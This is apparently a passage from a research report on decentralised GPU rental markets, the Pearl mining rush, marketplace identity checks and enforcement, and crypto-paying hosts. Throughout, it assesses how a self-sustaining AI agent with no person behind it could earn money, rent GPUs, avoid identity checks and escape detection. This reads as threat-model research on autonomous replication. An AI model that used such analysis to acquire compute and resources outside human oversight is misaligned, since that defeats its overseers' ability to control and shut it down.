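io.net's own figures for 2026 cover earnings, not hardware. Network earnings had averaged $35,000 to $36,000 a day since March, according to CoinDesk Research's *New Era for Tokenomics* (2026), which io.net commissioned. The table compares this with earlier periods, using quarterly revenue from Own Your Mind and the $20 million total from SolanaFloor.

| Period | Network earnings per day |
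|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | $34,000 |
| January to March 2025 | $63,000 |
| April to 20 October 2025 | $55,000 at most |
| March to June 2026 | $35,000 to $36,000 |

io.net's June press release, *io.net to Burn Up to 12M Tokens as Network Closes $8M Deal* (2026), calls this the company's strongest period of commercial traction. Earnings had been rising since March but were still more than 40% below their early 2025 level. The press release gives no GPU count.

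Even so, io.net was much busier than Akash, where renters spent about $2,800 a day in the first quarter of 2026. At the median prices of November 2026, io.net's earnings would pay to run about 20 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro continuously, compared with one and a half for Akash. The company was also processing up to 4 billion tokens a day through OpenRouter, more than twice AkashML's volume earlier in the year.

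Much of the money comes from one customer. The $8 million contract in the press release brings in about $650,000 a month, or $21,000 a day. If the daily average includes it, that customer accounts for 60% of earnings, and everyone else spends about $14,000 a day. The contract is good evidence that io.net can deliver GPUs to a company that negotiates with it. It is weaker evidence of what an unknown customer can rent at short notice.

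In October 2025, io.net stopped offering "bare metal" (whole physical servers without virtualisation) through its website and told customers who wanted it to contact the sales team. Virtual machines are still available on demand.

### Does the new payment system stop rewarding idle GPUs?

CoinDesk Research calls fixed token rewards the "original sin" of these networks, because supply grows ahead of demand and suppliers leave when the token's price falls. Since 11 June 2026, io.net has used a different system, which the company describes in *The Incentive Dynamic Engine (IDE)*. Every hour, it calculates the total amount in dollars that it owes suppliers:

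$$H = N \times (\text{ROI} + Z)$$

$N$ is the number of active GPUs, ROI is the target return for each supplier, and $Z$ covers operating costs. io.net pays this amount in IO at the current price, then divides its revenue from customers, $R$, by $H$. If the ratio is above 1, the company destroys at least half of the surplus tokens. If the ratio is below 1, the company covers the difference from reserves, which consist of newly issued tokens and, as a backup, customers' payments.

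Suppose the company owes each active GPU 25 cents an hour. Revenue of $35,500 a day is about $1,480 an hour, which would cover about 5,900 GPUs. If 10,000 were active, the ratio would be 0.59 and the reserves would have to supply the other 41% of the payout.

The plan's payout formula doesn't account for whether a GPU has a customer, so an idle machine still earns money if io.net counts it as active. The plan therefore falls short of how Own Your Mind described it when welcoming it, as a move to paying suppliers for the work their GPUs do rather than for having them. The payout is now in dollars, which should keep suppliers from leaving when the token falls. In simulations by CryptoEcon Lab, a research firm, suppliers' income held steady through a 55% drop in demand and, separately, a 50% drop in the token's price.

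Fixed dollar payouts could also make faking more attractive, because the deposit is still in tokens. If the price of IO halved, a 200 IO deposit would fall from about $23 to $11, while a reward of, for example, $1 a day would stay the same. To deter faking, the checks would have to catch 8% of fakes a day instead of 4%, unless the company required a larger deposit.

io.net's Agent Cloud lets AI agents buy, deploy and manage computing without a person's involvement. But io.net runs the matching, billing and job scheduling on its own servers, and Own Your Mind notes that the company can refuse any customer or supplier. An agent renting through io.net would therefore depend on one company, as it would if it rented through Vast.ai.

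### GPU.net and resold capacity

In late 2025, GPU.net advertised 121,000 GPUs from 42 providers, more than almost any other marketplace. That would be six times as many as Vast.ai. The average would be about 2,900 per provider, so many providers were presumably data-centre companies rather than people with gaming cards.

In *GPU.net*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel describe trying to rent some of GPU.net's advertised GPUs for SemiAnalysis' ClusterMAX ratings. The price of $2.15 an hour for an H100 was reasonable, but the testers got a booking error for every SXM H100 and H200, the version built for servers with fast NVLink connections. They eventually rented one PCIe H100 and a machine with two L40S cards, each of which started in about two minutes. One had GPU drivers but not Docker, a common program for running containers, and the other had Docker but no drivers.

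Either machine could hold Qwen3.8 27B, even at 16 bits per weight, but not the larger open-weight models, which need the kind of linked server that the testers couldn't book.

The testers then traced the H100 to a Montreal data centre run by NexGen Cloud, whose Hyperstack service rents GPUs directly to the public. The L40S machine belonged to Sharon AI, a GPU cloud company with a data centre in Melbourne. GPU.net had labelled them "North America" and "Australia". In both cases GPU.net, which presents itself as decentralised, was reselling capacity from a conventional cloud.

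Two machines are too few to show how much of the 121,000 is resold, but they do show why totals from different marketplaces shouldn't be added together. A single H100 in Montreal may appear in Hyperstack's own stock, in GPU.net's and in any other reseller's. The same applies to io.net, which Carpinito describes as an aggregator that works with other networks, including Render, Filecoin and Aethir.

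Resale may also explain the booking errors. If the owner rents a GPU to a direct customer, a reseller's website can keep listing it until someone tries to book it. Owners have little reason to reserve machines for a reseller when they can rent them out themselves, so resold capacity is likely to disappear early in a shortage.

When an agent rents through a reseller, two companies can cut it off instead of one. GPU.net can close the agent's account, and the cloud company that owns the server can turn the server off. The owner may know less about the customer than it would in a direct sale, since its contract is with the reseller. But it can still see that something is wrong with a machine in its own building, and it knows which reseller to ask.

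### Aethir and Clore

Aethir also combines GPUs from many suppliers and rents them out for AI and for cloud gaming, in which a remote computer runs a game and streams the picture to the player. Nanos, Nishball and Patel report in *Aethir* that the service isn't self-service, because prospective customers have to fill out a form to buy GPU time. Investors can stake tokens on the network's GPUs, so the network is open mainly to investors. The reviewers thought the model was useful for gaming but had not yet taken off for AI.

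Aethir's revenue suggests a larger business than that verdict implies. It rose by 96% in the first quarter of 2025 and by about another 15% in the second, according to a Messari report summarised in *Aethir thrives in H1 as revenue soars 96% on AI demand* (Gitonga, 2025). Both accounts can be true if most of the revenue comes from gaming companies and large contract customers, who would not need a self-service website.

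Aethir's claims about its fleet are harder to believe if each "GPU container" is a whole GPU. In 2025, it advertised more than 430,000 containers and revenue of roughly $150 million a year. That averages about four cents per container per hour, less than half the lowest price for an old RTX 3090 on Vast.ai. Most containers must have been idle, or many were small shares of a GPU, which is possible in cloud gaming because several players can use one card.

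Clore is closer to the usual idea of a decentralised GPU market. Its suppliers are hobbyists and small cryptocurrency miners, and it encourages customers to pay in cryptocurrency. Nanos, Nishball and Patel report in *Clore* that the testers had trouble even creating an account, and question whether the platform has the security, reliability and networking that users of GPU clusters expect.

In March 2026, Clore's home page, *The world's largest supercomputer, built just for you*, listed 4,683 GPUs as "active" and 6,642 as "available". The page also advertised more than 590,000 GB of RAM, a total that matches its active and available RAM added together, which suggests that the two GPU counts should be added too. Clore would then have had 11,325 GPUs, 41% of them active, although a caption calls them "never idle". If the 6,642 available GPUs were instead the whole fleet, 71% were in use.

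### Nominal and deliverable capacity

A real GPU can be idle and available to rent, yet do less work than its data sheet specifies. Li and colleagues divide the gap between nominal and deliverable capacity into three parts: slow links limit the performance of groups of chips; heat, faults and other users reduce what each machine can do at a given moment; and some suppliers lie about what they have or where it is. None of this appears on a data sheet, so a network has to measure its machines while they run.

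Their own installation in Shanghai, for example, has ten servers with eight GPUs each, or 80 in total, from Nvidia, AMD and two Chinese makers. Adjusting for the types of chip, the team rates them as equivalent to 59.5 H100s. In a 720-hour month, billed use came to about 33,000 H100-equivalent hours, as much as 46 H100s running continuously. An advertisement for "80 GPUs" would have been true, but a reader who assumed 80 H100s in constant use would have overestimated the work delivered by more than 70%.

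The team measured its own servers in one place, so it had no motive to make false claims about them. Its results therefore support the first two parts of the theory better than the third, and its method for deterring false claims still needs to be tested on servers run by strangers.

The links between GPUs matter most for an agent that wants to run a large model. io.net's documentation describes a virtual private network that connects suppliers' machines by sending encrypted traffic over ordinary internet connections. Customers can use scattered GPUs as one cluster this way, which works well for jobs that split into independent pieces, but Kimi K3.1 Pro would run very slowly on it. So a renter can't tell whether 16 suitable GPUs are in the same building, even if they carry io.net's strictest label, "cluster-ready".

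## The Pearl mining rush of May 2026: how a small rental market absorbs new demand

In May 2026, people began renting gaming cards on Vast.ai to mine a new cryptocurrency called Pearl. The rush was close to a natural experiment on how much extra demand a marketplace can take before it runs out of machines, which a count of GPUs doesn't show. Basu measured what happened to prices and utilisation.

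### A currency mined with the arithmetic of AI

Many cryptocurrencies pay miners to do computation that secures the ledger. This computation has to be hard to do but easy to check, and in Bitcoin it has no other use. *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (2025) proposes using the multiplication of matrices (tables of numbers) for this purpose. Most of the computation in AI models is matrix multiplication, so in principle one GPU could serve a paying customer and mine at the same time. Pearl Research Labs used this design to build Pearl, whose token is PRL.

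A miner fills two large matrices with whole numbers from −64 to 64 and commits to them with a hash, a short digital fingerprint. The miner then adds noise derived from that hash, multiplies the matrices and hashes the result. If the final hash meets a target, the miner wins a block of new PRL. Other computers on the network check the multiplication but not where the numbers came from, so a miner earns as much from random numbers as from the weights of a real model.

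Basu confirmed this with a program that multiplied only random matrices. A mining pool, which combines many miners' work and splits the rewards, accepted 44 of the program's results. The most popular mining program, alpha-miner, probably does the same. Basu found no text relating to AI models in its code. Developers can hide such text, but alpha-miner also used less than 4 GB of GPU memory, which suggests that no sizeable model was running.

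Some Pearl mining may be useful. The cloud company Together AI sells inference on one model at more than 25% below its usual price and recovers the discount in PRL. According to Tom's Hardware's *New AI-compute cryptocurrency Pearl sparks a GPU mining rush* (2026), the service mines while it answers customers' requests. Basu instead describes the arrangement as a subsidy, in which Together AI's own GPUs run the inference separately from the mining network. In either case, Philpot (2026) points out in *Pearl (PRL)* that this was a single service, alongside many miners with no customers.

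### Prices and utilisation on Vast.ai

Basu took prices and utilisation from Vast.ai's public history. The prices below are in dollars per hour.

| GPU | Price before | Price after | Rise | Utilisation before | Utilisation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3070 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 80% | 56% | 92% |
| RTX 3080 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 42% | 49% | 95% |
| RTX 3090 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 31% | 60% | 97% |
| RTX A4000 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 40% | 47% | 87% |
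| RTX 4090 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 53% | 64% | 97% |
| Budget average | – | – | 38% | 57% | 94% |

The plain average of the five price rises is 49%, so the 38% must include other cards or give some cards more weight.

Basu also gives two figures for the increase in the RTX 3090's price. In the table it is 31%, but in the text the median rises 90%, from $0.145 to $0.276, in the two weeks after alpha-miner's public release on 15 May. The 31% figure may be an average over a longer period that includes the weeks before the release.

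Utilisation of the RTX 3090 rose from 57% to 77% between March and mid-May while the price stayed at about $0.15. After 15 May, utilisation went above 95% and the price nearly doubled. The market could take on many new renters without a price rise while it had plenty of idle cards, but prices jumped once few idle cards were left.

Availability changed more than price. If Vast.ai had about 2,000 budget machines, as Basu estimates, the number idle fell from 860 to 120, so an agent looking for a replacement would have had 86% fewer to choose from. Agents with fixed-price rentals would have kept their old price until their contracts ended, but miners could have outbid any agent on a cheaper interruptible rental.

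### How much of the rise came from Pearl

Demand for AI was growing anyway, so some of the 38% might have happened without Pearl. Basu estimates Pearl's share with a method called difference-in-differences. It compares the change in a group that an event affected with the change in a similar group that it didn't affect. Here the affected group is budget GPUs and the comparison group is H100s and H200s, whose prices rose by about 15%:

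$$38\% - 15\% = 23 \text{ percentage points}$$

Tom's Hardware's *AI cryptomining network's 320,000 RTX 3090-class GPUs allegedly burn 112 megawatts* attributes the whole 38% to Pearl, but the paper's own estimate for Pearl is 23 percentage points.

The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that without Pearl, the prices of both groups would have risen by the same percentage. Researchers can't test this directly, so they usually check whether the groups' prices moved together beforehand. Basu cites six months of stable budget prices as support, but that covers only one group. The evidence on the other group is mixed, since one-year H100 contracts became much more expensive over the winter while SemiAnalysis' blended H100 index barely moved.

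The comparison group was also exposed to Pearl mining, since Philpot reports that the official mining pool accepted only H100s and H200s. If miners pushed up the price of those chips too, subtracting the full 15% removes part of Pearl's effect, and the 23-point estimate of that effect is too low.

Basu dates Pearl's launch to March and attributes the spring rise in utilisation to it, but Philpot dates the launch to 27 April, and Tom's Hardware also puts it in late April. If the later date is right, Pearl can't have caused a rise that began in March. In about 30 April, MiningBoard, a site that tracks mining and rental income, listed the RTX 4090 at $0.44 an hour on Vast.ai, already well above Basu's "before" price of $0.34. The two sources may measure prices differently, but general demand for AI could account for some of the increase.

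The sudden jump after 15 May is harder to explain without Pearl. Together AI announced its partnership on the same day, so the data can't separate the effect of the new software from that of the publicity.

Basu calculates from the 23-point increase that Pearl cost renters about $600,000 a year, and calls this a deadweight loss, meaning value that nobody receives. The calculation applies the increase to all 2,000 machines for every hour of a year, which overstates the cost if some machines are idle or the price falls back. Most of the money went to suppliers, so it was a transfer, not a deadweight loss. The wasted electricity and the research that people could no longer afford were real losses, but the $600,000 doesn't measure them.

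### A few hundred machines in a network of hundreds of thousands

Utilisation of the 2,000 machines rose from 57% to 94%, so the number rented grew from 1,140 to 1,880, a net increase of 740. Miners may have rented more than 740 if they also displaced other customers. The number rented rose by 65% while the price rose by 38%. Basu describes the market's response as "near-unit elasticity" based on the 37-percentage-point rise in utilisation, which is close to the percentage rise in price.

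At about 21 cents an hour, those 740 machines would cost roughly $3,700 a day. That was enough to rent nearly all the low-priced machines on one of the largest GPU marketplaces, but it is only slightly more than the cost of running two copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro at November's median prices.

Basu estimates the combined speed of Pearl's entire network at 24 exahashes per second (EH/s), equivalent to about 320,000 RTX 3090s. The 740 machines on Vast.ai are about 0.2% of that number, and all 20,000 GPUs that the marketplace advertises would be 6%. Tom's Hardware reported in May that most of the mining ran on cloud machines rented from services such as RunPod and Vast.ai. If so, nearly all of those machines must have come from services other than Vast.ai.

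Many of the GPUs mining Pearl were probably ones their owners couldn't easily rent out. Philpot quotes a sales expert at Luxor, the mining-services company where Philpot also works, as saying that Pearl suits GPUs without the fast networking that AI training needs. Mining also needs little memory or storage. Some suppliers also switched from renting to mining, including a miner cited by Basu who moved five RTX 5090s from an AI rental service to Pearl. The rush could therefore reduce the supply of rental machines while adding to demand.

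Basu also sampled 8,012 workers (machines connected to a mining pool) and classified each by its mining speed. The workers belonged to the 15 largest miners in a pool with 21% of the network's speed. Only 289 workers, or 3.6%, were at least as fast as an H100. If each worker ran at roughly the middle of its speed range, the sample supplied only about 5% of the network's speed. The H100-class machines would account for around 15% of the sample's speed, since each does several times the work of a gaming card. Classifying by speed also puts A100s in the same class as RTX 3090s, so the share of data-centre GPUs was probably higher than 3.6%.

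### Mining as income for an agent

Mining would suit a self-sustaining agent in one respect, because it doesn't need to find a client or persuade anyone to trust its work. A miner's daily income is

$$\text{income} = \frac{h}{H} \times E \times P$$

where $h$ is the miner's speed, $H$ the speed of the whole network, $E$ the number of new coins a day and $P$ the price of a coin. Kryptex's *PRL mining pool* (2026) gives the example of a miner with a fifth of a network's speed, who gets a fifth of the reward. If a newcomer doubles the network's speed, the first miner's share falls to a tenth without any change in their costs.

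Basu calculated returns for four rented GPUs at a PRL price of $0.76. The last column applies the same earnings to the median asking prices Basu recorded on 31 May. For the RTX 3060 Ti, it uses the median for the whole budget tier.

| GPU | Rent per hour | PRL per hour | Return | Break-even PRL price | Return at median rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 Ti | $0.10 | 0.22 | +67% | $0.46 | −7% |
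| RTX 3090 | $0.20 | 0.26 | −1% | $0.77 | −42% |
| RTX 4090 | $0.55 | 0.88 | +22% | $0.63 | −29% |
| H100 SXM | $1.50 | 2.15 | +9% | $0.70 | −61% |

Renters could profit only if they found unusually cheap machines, and even then the profit was small. An RTX 3060 Ti at $0.10 an hour would clear $1.61 a day, so an agent would need eight of them to rent one RTX 4090 and run a small model on it. To pay for Kimi K3.1 Pro, it would need about 1,100. This is more than the 740 machines that had just filled the market, so the agent's own demand would drive up the rent.

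The paper describes data-centre GPUs as unprofitable, although its own table lists a 9% return for the H100. The claim is based on one AMD chip, an MI300X, that mined for 22 minutes and earned 0.01 PRL. Based on its speed relative to an RTX 3090, it should have earned about 0.3 PRL. New miners often have to wait to receive their full share of a pool's payouts, which may explain the difference. At the expected rate, the MI300X would still have lost about 68% of its rent, instead of 99%.

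A longer trial has a similar problem. Basu rented several RTX 3090s for about eight hours for a total of $5.70, earned 1.2477 PRL and reported a loss of $5.44. That loss implies a PRL price of $0.21. At the stated price of $0.76, the loss would be $4.75, or 83% of the rent. The break-even table may also be too optimistic. The rental rates imply between 20 and 34 GPU-hours, which should have earned 5 to 9 PRL according to the table, several times more than the trial earned. These errors don't affect the measurements of prices and utilisation, which don't depend on the price of PRL.

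Basu also estimates that the network as a whole was close to breaking even, with $1.63 million a day in rewards and $1.54 million in costs. Kryptex (2026) gives a lower figure for new coins on 3 June, about 1.69 million a day. At $0.759 each, those were worth $1.28 million, less than Basu's estimate of costs. But Basu assumes that every miner rents at 20 cents an hour. An owner would spend only 3.5 cents an hour on electricity, given Basu's estimate of 350 watts and a price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Owners can keep mining long after renters start to lose money, so an agent on rented GPUs would be among the first to be priced out.

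Renters could briefly make a profit. PRL rose from $0.30 on 22 May to $1.70 on 28 May, when the earnings in Basu's table would have been worth 2.2 to 3.7 times the rent. By 31 May, the price had fallen to $0.61, so an agent that held its coins for those three days would have lost 64% of their value while still owing rent in dollars.

### Pearl and rental prices by late 2026

Pearl kept growing after the rush. The table combines Kryptex's figures for 3 June with those in MiningBoard's *Pearl Preis*, from about 22 June, and *PearlHash*, from 14 November. Income is given per terahash per second (TH/s), a millionth of an EH/s. An RTX 3090 mines at roughly 75 to 120 TH/s.

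| Date | PRL price | Network speed | Daily income per TH/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June | $0.76 | 26.7 EH/s | 4.8 cents |
| About 22 June | $0.56 | 29.1 EH/s | 2.3 cents |
| 14 November | $1.54 | 83.7 EH/s | 1.7 cents |

Estimated revenue from mining Pearl on an RTX 5090 fell from $33.80 to $17.19 a day during the spring, according to Tom's Hardware. Income per TH/s halved in June, partly because Pearl's price fell and partly because blocks slowed from one every 136 seconds to one every 194. By November, the price was double its early June level, but the network had three times the computing speed and issued far fewer new coins a day. In mid-November, an RTX 5090 earned $3.94 a day after electricity.

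The token's price remained volatile. FXEmpire's *Pearl* put it at $0.588 on 12 September, and FXEmpire's *Pearl (PRL)* put it at $1.46 on 31 October. By early November it had traded as low as $0.14 and as high as $2.46, and CoinGecko's *PEARL Price* valued all the coins in circulation at $577 million. Selling about $107,000 of PRL at once across the listed exchanges would have lowered the price by 2%. This would not hinder an agent with a few cards, but it would matter to anyone selling a large holding quickly.

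Mining on rented cards was no longer profitable. In November, the cheapest RTX 3090 on Vast.ai cost $2.40 a day ($0.10 an hour) and would have mined PRL worth between $1.26 and $2.02. Owners also earned more by renting out their cards than by mining. MiningBoard estimated that an RTX 5090 could earn $10.70 a day from AI rental, almost three times its mining profit, and that an RTX 4090 could earn $7.82, compared with $2.80 from mining.

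Few people would now buy a gaming card just to mine Pearl. The cheapest RTX 5090s in the United States cost over $5,000 in September, more than double the launch price, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026). At November's mining profit, a $5,000 card would take about three and a half years to pay for itself.

Rents have only partly returned to their old level. A typical RTX 3090 on Vast.ai cost $0.20 an hour in November, down from the $0.276 that Basu recorded in late May but still above the earlier $0.15. The RTX 4090 cost about $0.47 in early December, compared with $0.51 after the rush and $0.34 before it. These prices come from different trackers, so small differences mean little. Mining no longer covers the cost of renting a card, so other demand is probably keeping rents above their old level.

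## Identity checks and usage rules that GPU marketplaces impose on renters

Even when a renter can pay and a machine is available, a GPU marketplace can demand identity documents, forbid certain uses or later close the account. Marketplaces tend to require more of suppliers than of renters. This may be because suppliers receive money, which brings in tax and money-laundering rules, though the marketplaces' terms only partly support this explanation.

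### Who has to prove their identity

Vast.ai checks the identity of its suppliers and, according to its page *Security and Compliance at Vast AI*, also looks into the ownership and source of funds of its data-centre partners. Its *Privacy Policy* (2025) lists a name, address, phone number and payment details among the things that users may provide. Users can decline, but they may then be unable to use some features. A name is weak evidence of identity unless someone verifies it. However, Vast.ai can compare accounts to find people who use more than one, and it keeps some data after an account closes so that it can investigate fraud.

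Render, a network that began by renting out GPUs for 3D graphics, runs a separate service called Dispersed for AI and other computing. The service's terms require suppliers to give their legal name, birth date, nationality and home address (Dispersed, 2026). The Render Network Foundation, which represents the network, can also ask for government identification and admits suppliers from a waiting list.

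The foundation promises only "reasonable efforts" to check renters' identity and background before granting them access. In the same document, it warns suppliers that nobody claims to have vetted the renters and that some may be "bad actors". The foundation can try to check renters without guaranteeing the result, so these passages don't show whether it checks nearly all of them or very few. Some renters come through other companies' services, and the foundation may know little about them beyond which company sent them.

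Akash's blockchain does not check the identity of renters or suppliers. Akash Network's *AEP-86*, a proposal for rating suppliers, would add five levels of trust. At the lowest, a supplier would only have to register on the blockchain and keep its software reachable. At the next, an independent auditor would have to confirm who operates the machines, though owning a domain name would be sufficient proof. The highest would require a registered business and an inspection of the data centre. Suppliers could still enter the market without identifying themselves, but renters could choose to accept only those that particular auditors have approved.

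Through its Homenode programme, Overclock Labs, the company behind Akash, also recruits people who have an RTX 4090 or 5090 at home. It asks these suppliers for a name, an email address and a wallet address, according to Akash Network's *Terms of Service* (2026) for the programme.

Solidus AI Tech is one of two smaller marketplaces that don't fit the pattern. It has its own token and accepts cryptocurrency, but its *Compute Marketplace* terms require all account holders to pass an identity check before they can use the service. A token and crypto payments therefore don't imply that renters are anonymous. The company published these terms unfinished, with the template's instruction to insert a jurisdiction still in the governing-law clause, so they are weaker evidence of what it does in practice.

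OctaSpace's *Terms & Conditions* (2026) mention no routine identity check for renters or suppliers, and one account can both rent and supply machines. OctaSpace can still refuse an account if sanctions or money-laundering law requires it.

| Marketplace | What renters need | What suppliers need | Who besides the supplier can cut off a renter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akash, used directly | A wallet and a deposit | Registration on the blockchain | No single company |
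| io.net | An account | Hardware tests and a token deposit | The company |
| OctaSpace | An account and a deposit | An account and a hardware test | The platform's operators |
| Render's Dispersed | A check that the foundation makes "reasonable efforts" to carry out | Personal details, and documents on request | The foundation |
| Solidus AI Tech | An identity check | An identity check | The company |
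| Vast.ai | An account and prepaid credit | An identity check and a hosting agreement | The company |

The terms of Dispersed, OctaSpace and Solidus AI Tech don't mention an extra check for large orders, but large orders often involve staff. Nanos and colleagues found that Vast.ai arranges clusters on request, and io.net sends customers who want whole physical servers to its sales team. Unlike an agent that needed one gaming card, an agent that needed two linked servers for Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably have to deal with staff, who could ask whatever they liked.

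### Why suppliers face more checks

Payouts explain some of the difference. Vast.ai's interest in its partners' source of funds looks like a precaution against money laundering, and Dispersed's privacy notice lists anti-money-laundering checks as a reason for collecting personal data. But OctaSpace also pays suppliers, in a dollar stablecoin, and its terms don't require them to prove who they are.

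Suppliers can also cheat in ways that renters can't. In 2024, people connected fake GPUs to io.net to collect token rewards, and a dishonest supplier can misstate a machine's location or read a customer's files. The Akash proposal mainly addresses these problems. Its listed aims are genuine hardware, accurate resource figures, availability, location and an accountable operator, and they don't include preventing money laundering.

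Renters can do harm too, by damaging a supplier's machine or using it to attack others. Dispersed's terms place most of that risk on the supplier, who must compensate the foundation and its partners for claims arising from renters' actions. The terms also generally cap what the foundation and its partners can owe a supplier at $1,000. The foundation therefore has little financial reason to screen renters thoroughly, although a scandal would hurt its reputation.

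### What the rules forbid

Most of the forbidden uses are crimes or attacks on other people's systems. OctaSpace bans malware, denial-of-service attacks, attempts to log in with stolen passwords, spam and phishing. Solidus AI Tech bans hacking, money laundering, fraudulent deepfakes and unauthorised surveillance or scraping. The *Terms of Service* that Akash's developers set for AkashChat, a chatbot service that runs on the Akash Network, forbid malicious code and automated abuse, among other things.

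Other rules protect the marketplace's business. For example, OctaSpace doesn't let renters run work for competing computing networks, and Solidus AI Tech forbids cryptocurrency mining in places that restrict it.

RunPod, a more conventional GPU cloud company, restricts what customers may run, much as the marketplaces that call themselves decentralised do. Breaking its rules can lead to suspension or termination, according to ConductAtlas, a website that records provisions in companies' terms.

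An agent that ran an open-weight model and earned money from honest coding work would break none of these usage rules. OctaSpace's rules provide for renters who deploy AI agents and hold those renters responsible for what the agents do. The obstacle for a self-sustaining agent is the account rules. OctaSpace and Solidus AI Tech both require customers to be at least 18 and legally able to enter a contract. OctaSpace also forbids creating accounts by automated means without its written permission.

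A program with no person or company behind it can't meet those conditions. It would be in breach from its first day, and the marketplace could close its account for that reason alone. Solidus AI Tech's identity check might stop such a program from getting an account. OctaSpace's terms describe no way to check whether an account holder is human, and an agent's rental could look the same as a developer's.

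### Controls that don't need identity papers

Payment often serves as an identity check. In *Why do I need to enter a payment method*, the cloud company Vultr says that a valid payment method verifies a customer's identity and limits automated abuse. This works for cards, but Vultr also accepts cryptocurrency through the payment company BitPay. What Vultr learns about those customers depends on what BitPay asks them.

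Vast.ai takes cryptocurrency through BitPay and Crypto.com, according to its *Billing* guide, so another company handles each payment and can refuse it. In 2021, BitPay agreed to pay $507,375 to settle a US Treasury case over payments from people in sanctioned countries. It had screened the merchants it worked for but had not checked the location data it held on their customers. GPU marketplaces similarly screen suppliers more closely than renters.

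OctaSpace takes deposits directly in the dollar stablecoin USDC, so it needs no payment company, but the issuer can still freeze the coins.

Sanctions rules apply even when a marketplace does not ask for identity documents. Homenode's terms exclude people in Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and parts of Ukraine, as well as anyone on the US Treasury's sanctions list. OctaSpace has a similar clause. Both rely partly on the customer's own declaration, but a marketplace can compare that declaration with other evidence. An IP address gives an approximate location, and OctaSpace reserves the right to block IP addresses. The Treasury's list also includes some cryptocurrency addresses, so a marketplace can check a wallet against it without knowing who owns the wallet.

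Advance payment can also make misconduct expensive. OctaSpace doesn't refund deposits, so a renter who loses an account may also lose the unused balance. An agent that prepaid for a week on eight B300s at November's median price would have about $12,500 at stake. Akash, however, returns the unused deposit when a supplier ends the lease. Vast.ai schedules a renter's machines and data for deletion once the credit reaches zero, so an agent whose payment is blocked could soon lose its stored weights as well as its GPUs.

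OctaSpace doesn't continuously monitor what renters run, and says it usually learns of violations from suppliers, other users, payment companies or the police. It can then suspend an account before it finishes investigating. Relying on complaints can work against spam and hacking, because the victims have a reason to complain. It is much less suited to finding an unsponsored agent that pays its rent and does ordinary work, since nobody may have anything to report.

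### What a supplier can do about a suspicious renter

Suppliers can turn off their machines during a rental, but their contracts discourage it. A supplier on Dispersed who stops a job early is not paid for it and receives a lower reputation score. OctaSpace forbids suppliers to interrupt a rental except when there is a genuine fault outside their control or when OctaSpace's own system pauses a background job. A Vast.ai supplier promises to keep the machine running until the contract's end date.

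Akash's proposal would also reward suppliers for not ending leases. To reach the second-highest level, a supplier would need to complete about 98% of its leases. A supplier with 100 leases could end only two early, unless the final rules made an exception for abuse. This requirement would protect renters from unreliable suppliers, but it would also discourage suppliers from ending a lease over a vague suspicion of abuse.

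Dispersed makes suppliers responsible for monitoring renters' activities on their machines, but forbids them from capturing or keeping any data or network traffic from a job. A supplier could notice that a machine is unusually busy, but would struggle to establish why. The foundation can end any job at any time without giving a reason, and the supplier still gets paid for the work done so far.

*Provider Content Moderation* (Murty, 2024) proposed protecting the reputations of Akash's suppliers with software that would compare a renter's job with a shared database of offensive applications. Each supplier could adapt the database to its own policies. The proposal was still a draft in July 2025, and its estimated completion date was the end of 2026. Such a database could catch well-known unwanted programs, but it would probably not distinguish a self-sustaining agent from other AI customers,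 because the agent could run the same inference software.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing hides a renter's data from the supplier. The processor encrypts the program's memory with keys that stay inside the chip. Before sending any secrets, the renter can request a signed report from the chip on its hardware and loaded software. Intel, AMD and Nvidia all make chips with these features. Nvidia's first GPU to have them was the H100, and its gaming cards lack them.

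The Akash proposal treats confidential computing as separate from the trust levels, so a supplier at the highest level might not offer it. An auditor would have to test for it by starting a protected program on the supplier's machine.

Without this protection, an agent with a wallet key on a rented machine would depend on the supplier's honesty. In *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance*, Vast.ai argues that suppliers have little incentive to look at renters' data, partly because finding and exploiting a valuable dataset takes effort and a good reputation takes time to build. This argument is weaker for a wallet key, which is small and lets a thief spend the agent's money immediately.

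Even with encryption, the supplier can still cut the power, disconnect the network or end the lease, and the marketplace can still close the account. The supplier can also see how much data the machine exchanges and with which addresses, even if it can't read the contents. Confidential computing would mainly weaken rules that depend on inspecting a renter's work, so enforcement would rely more on accounts, payments and complaints.

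### Evidence of enforcement

These marketplaces' terms allow them to act against renters, but it is unclear how often they do. None appears to publish how many renter accounts it has suspended, how many complaints it has received or how quickly it responded. The clearest known case of enforcement on these networks involved suppliers, when io.net tested suspicious devices in 2024 and banned those that failed.

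In *Security and Compliance at Vast AI*, a page promoting the safety of customers' data, Vast.ai claims a six-year record without a major incident. This is little evidence of how often renters misuse the machines, because the page is about data safety and a company could remove many abusive renters without ever having a major incident.

SemiAnalysis' testers reported problems when they tried to rent GPUs on Akash, GPU.net and Vast.ai, but they didn't report being stopped by an identity check. This indirectly suggests that small orders from ordinary customers go through without much scrutiny. It doesn't show what would happen to an account that raised suspicion, because the testers were professionals at a known company and had nothing to hide.

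## Hosting companies that take cryptocurrency and skip identity checks

An agent that buys its inference from a model seller needs only a small server of its own, and small servers are much easier to rent than GPUs. Many hosting companies offer a virtual private server (VPS) for a few dollars a month. Some take cryptocurrency and ask a new customer for little more than an email address, which lets them avoid the work of checking documents and the losses from stolen cards.

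### Privacy-minded hosts and bulletproof hosts

A hosting company that asks for little information at sign-up may still obey the law. Privacy-minded hosts keep little data about their customers, who may be activists, journalists or people without a bank card. These hosts comply when a court orders them to hand over records or switch off a server, but the records may contain only an email address and a payment.

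"Bulletproof" hosts sell protection from complaints and the police. *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, defines a bulletproof host as one that knowingly and intentionally markets and leases its infrastructure to cybercriminals. These hosts don't cooperate in good faith with court orders or victims' complaints, and some demand onerous paperwork before they will consider a takedown request.

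Many hosts fall in between. The security company Recorded Future notes in *One Step Ahead* that some answer only selected abuse reports, which lets them plausibly deny that they help criminals. A host that skips identity checks is therefore not necessarily bulletproof.

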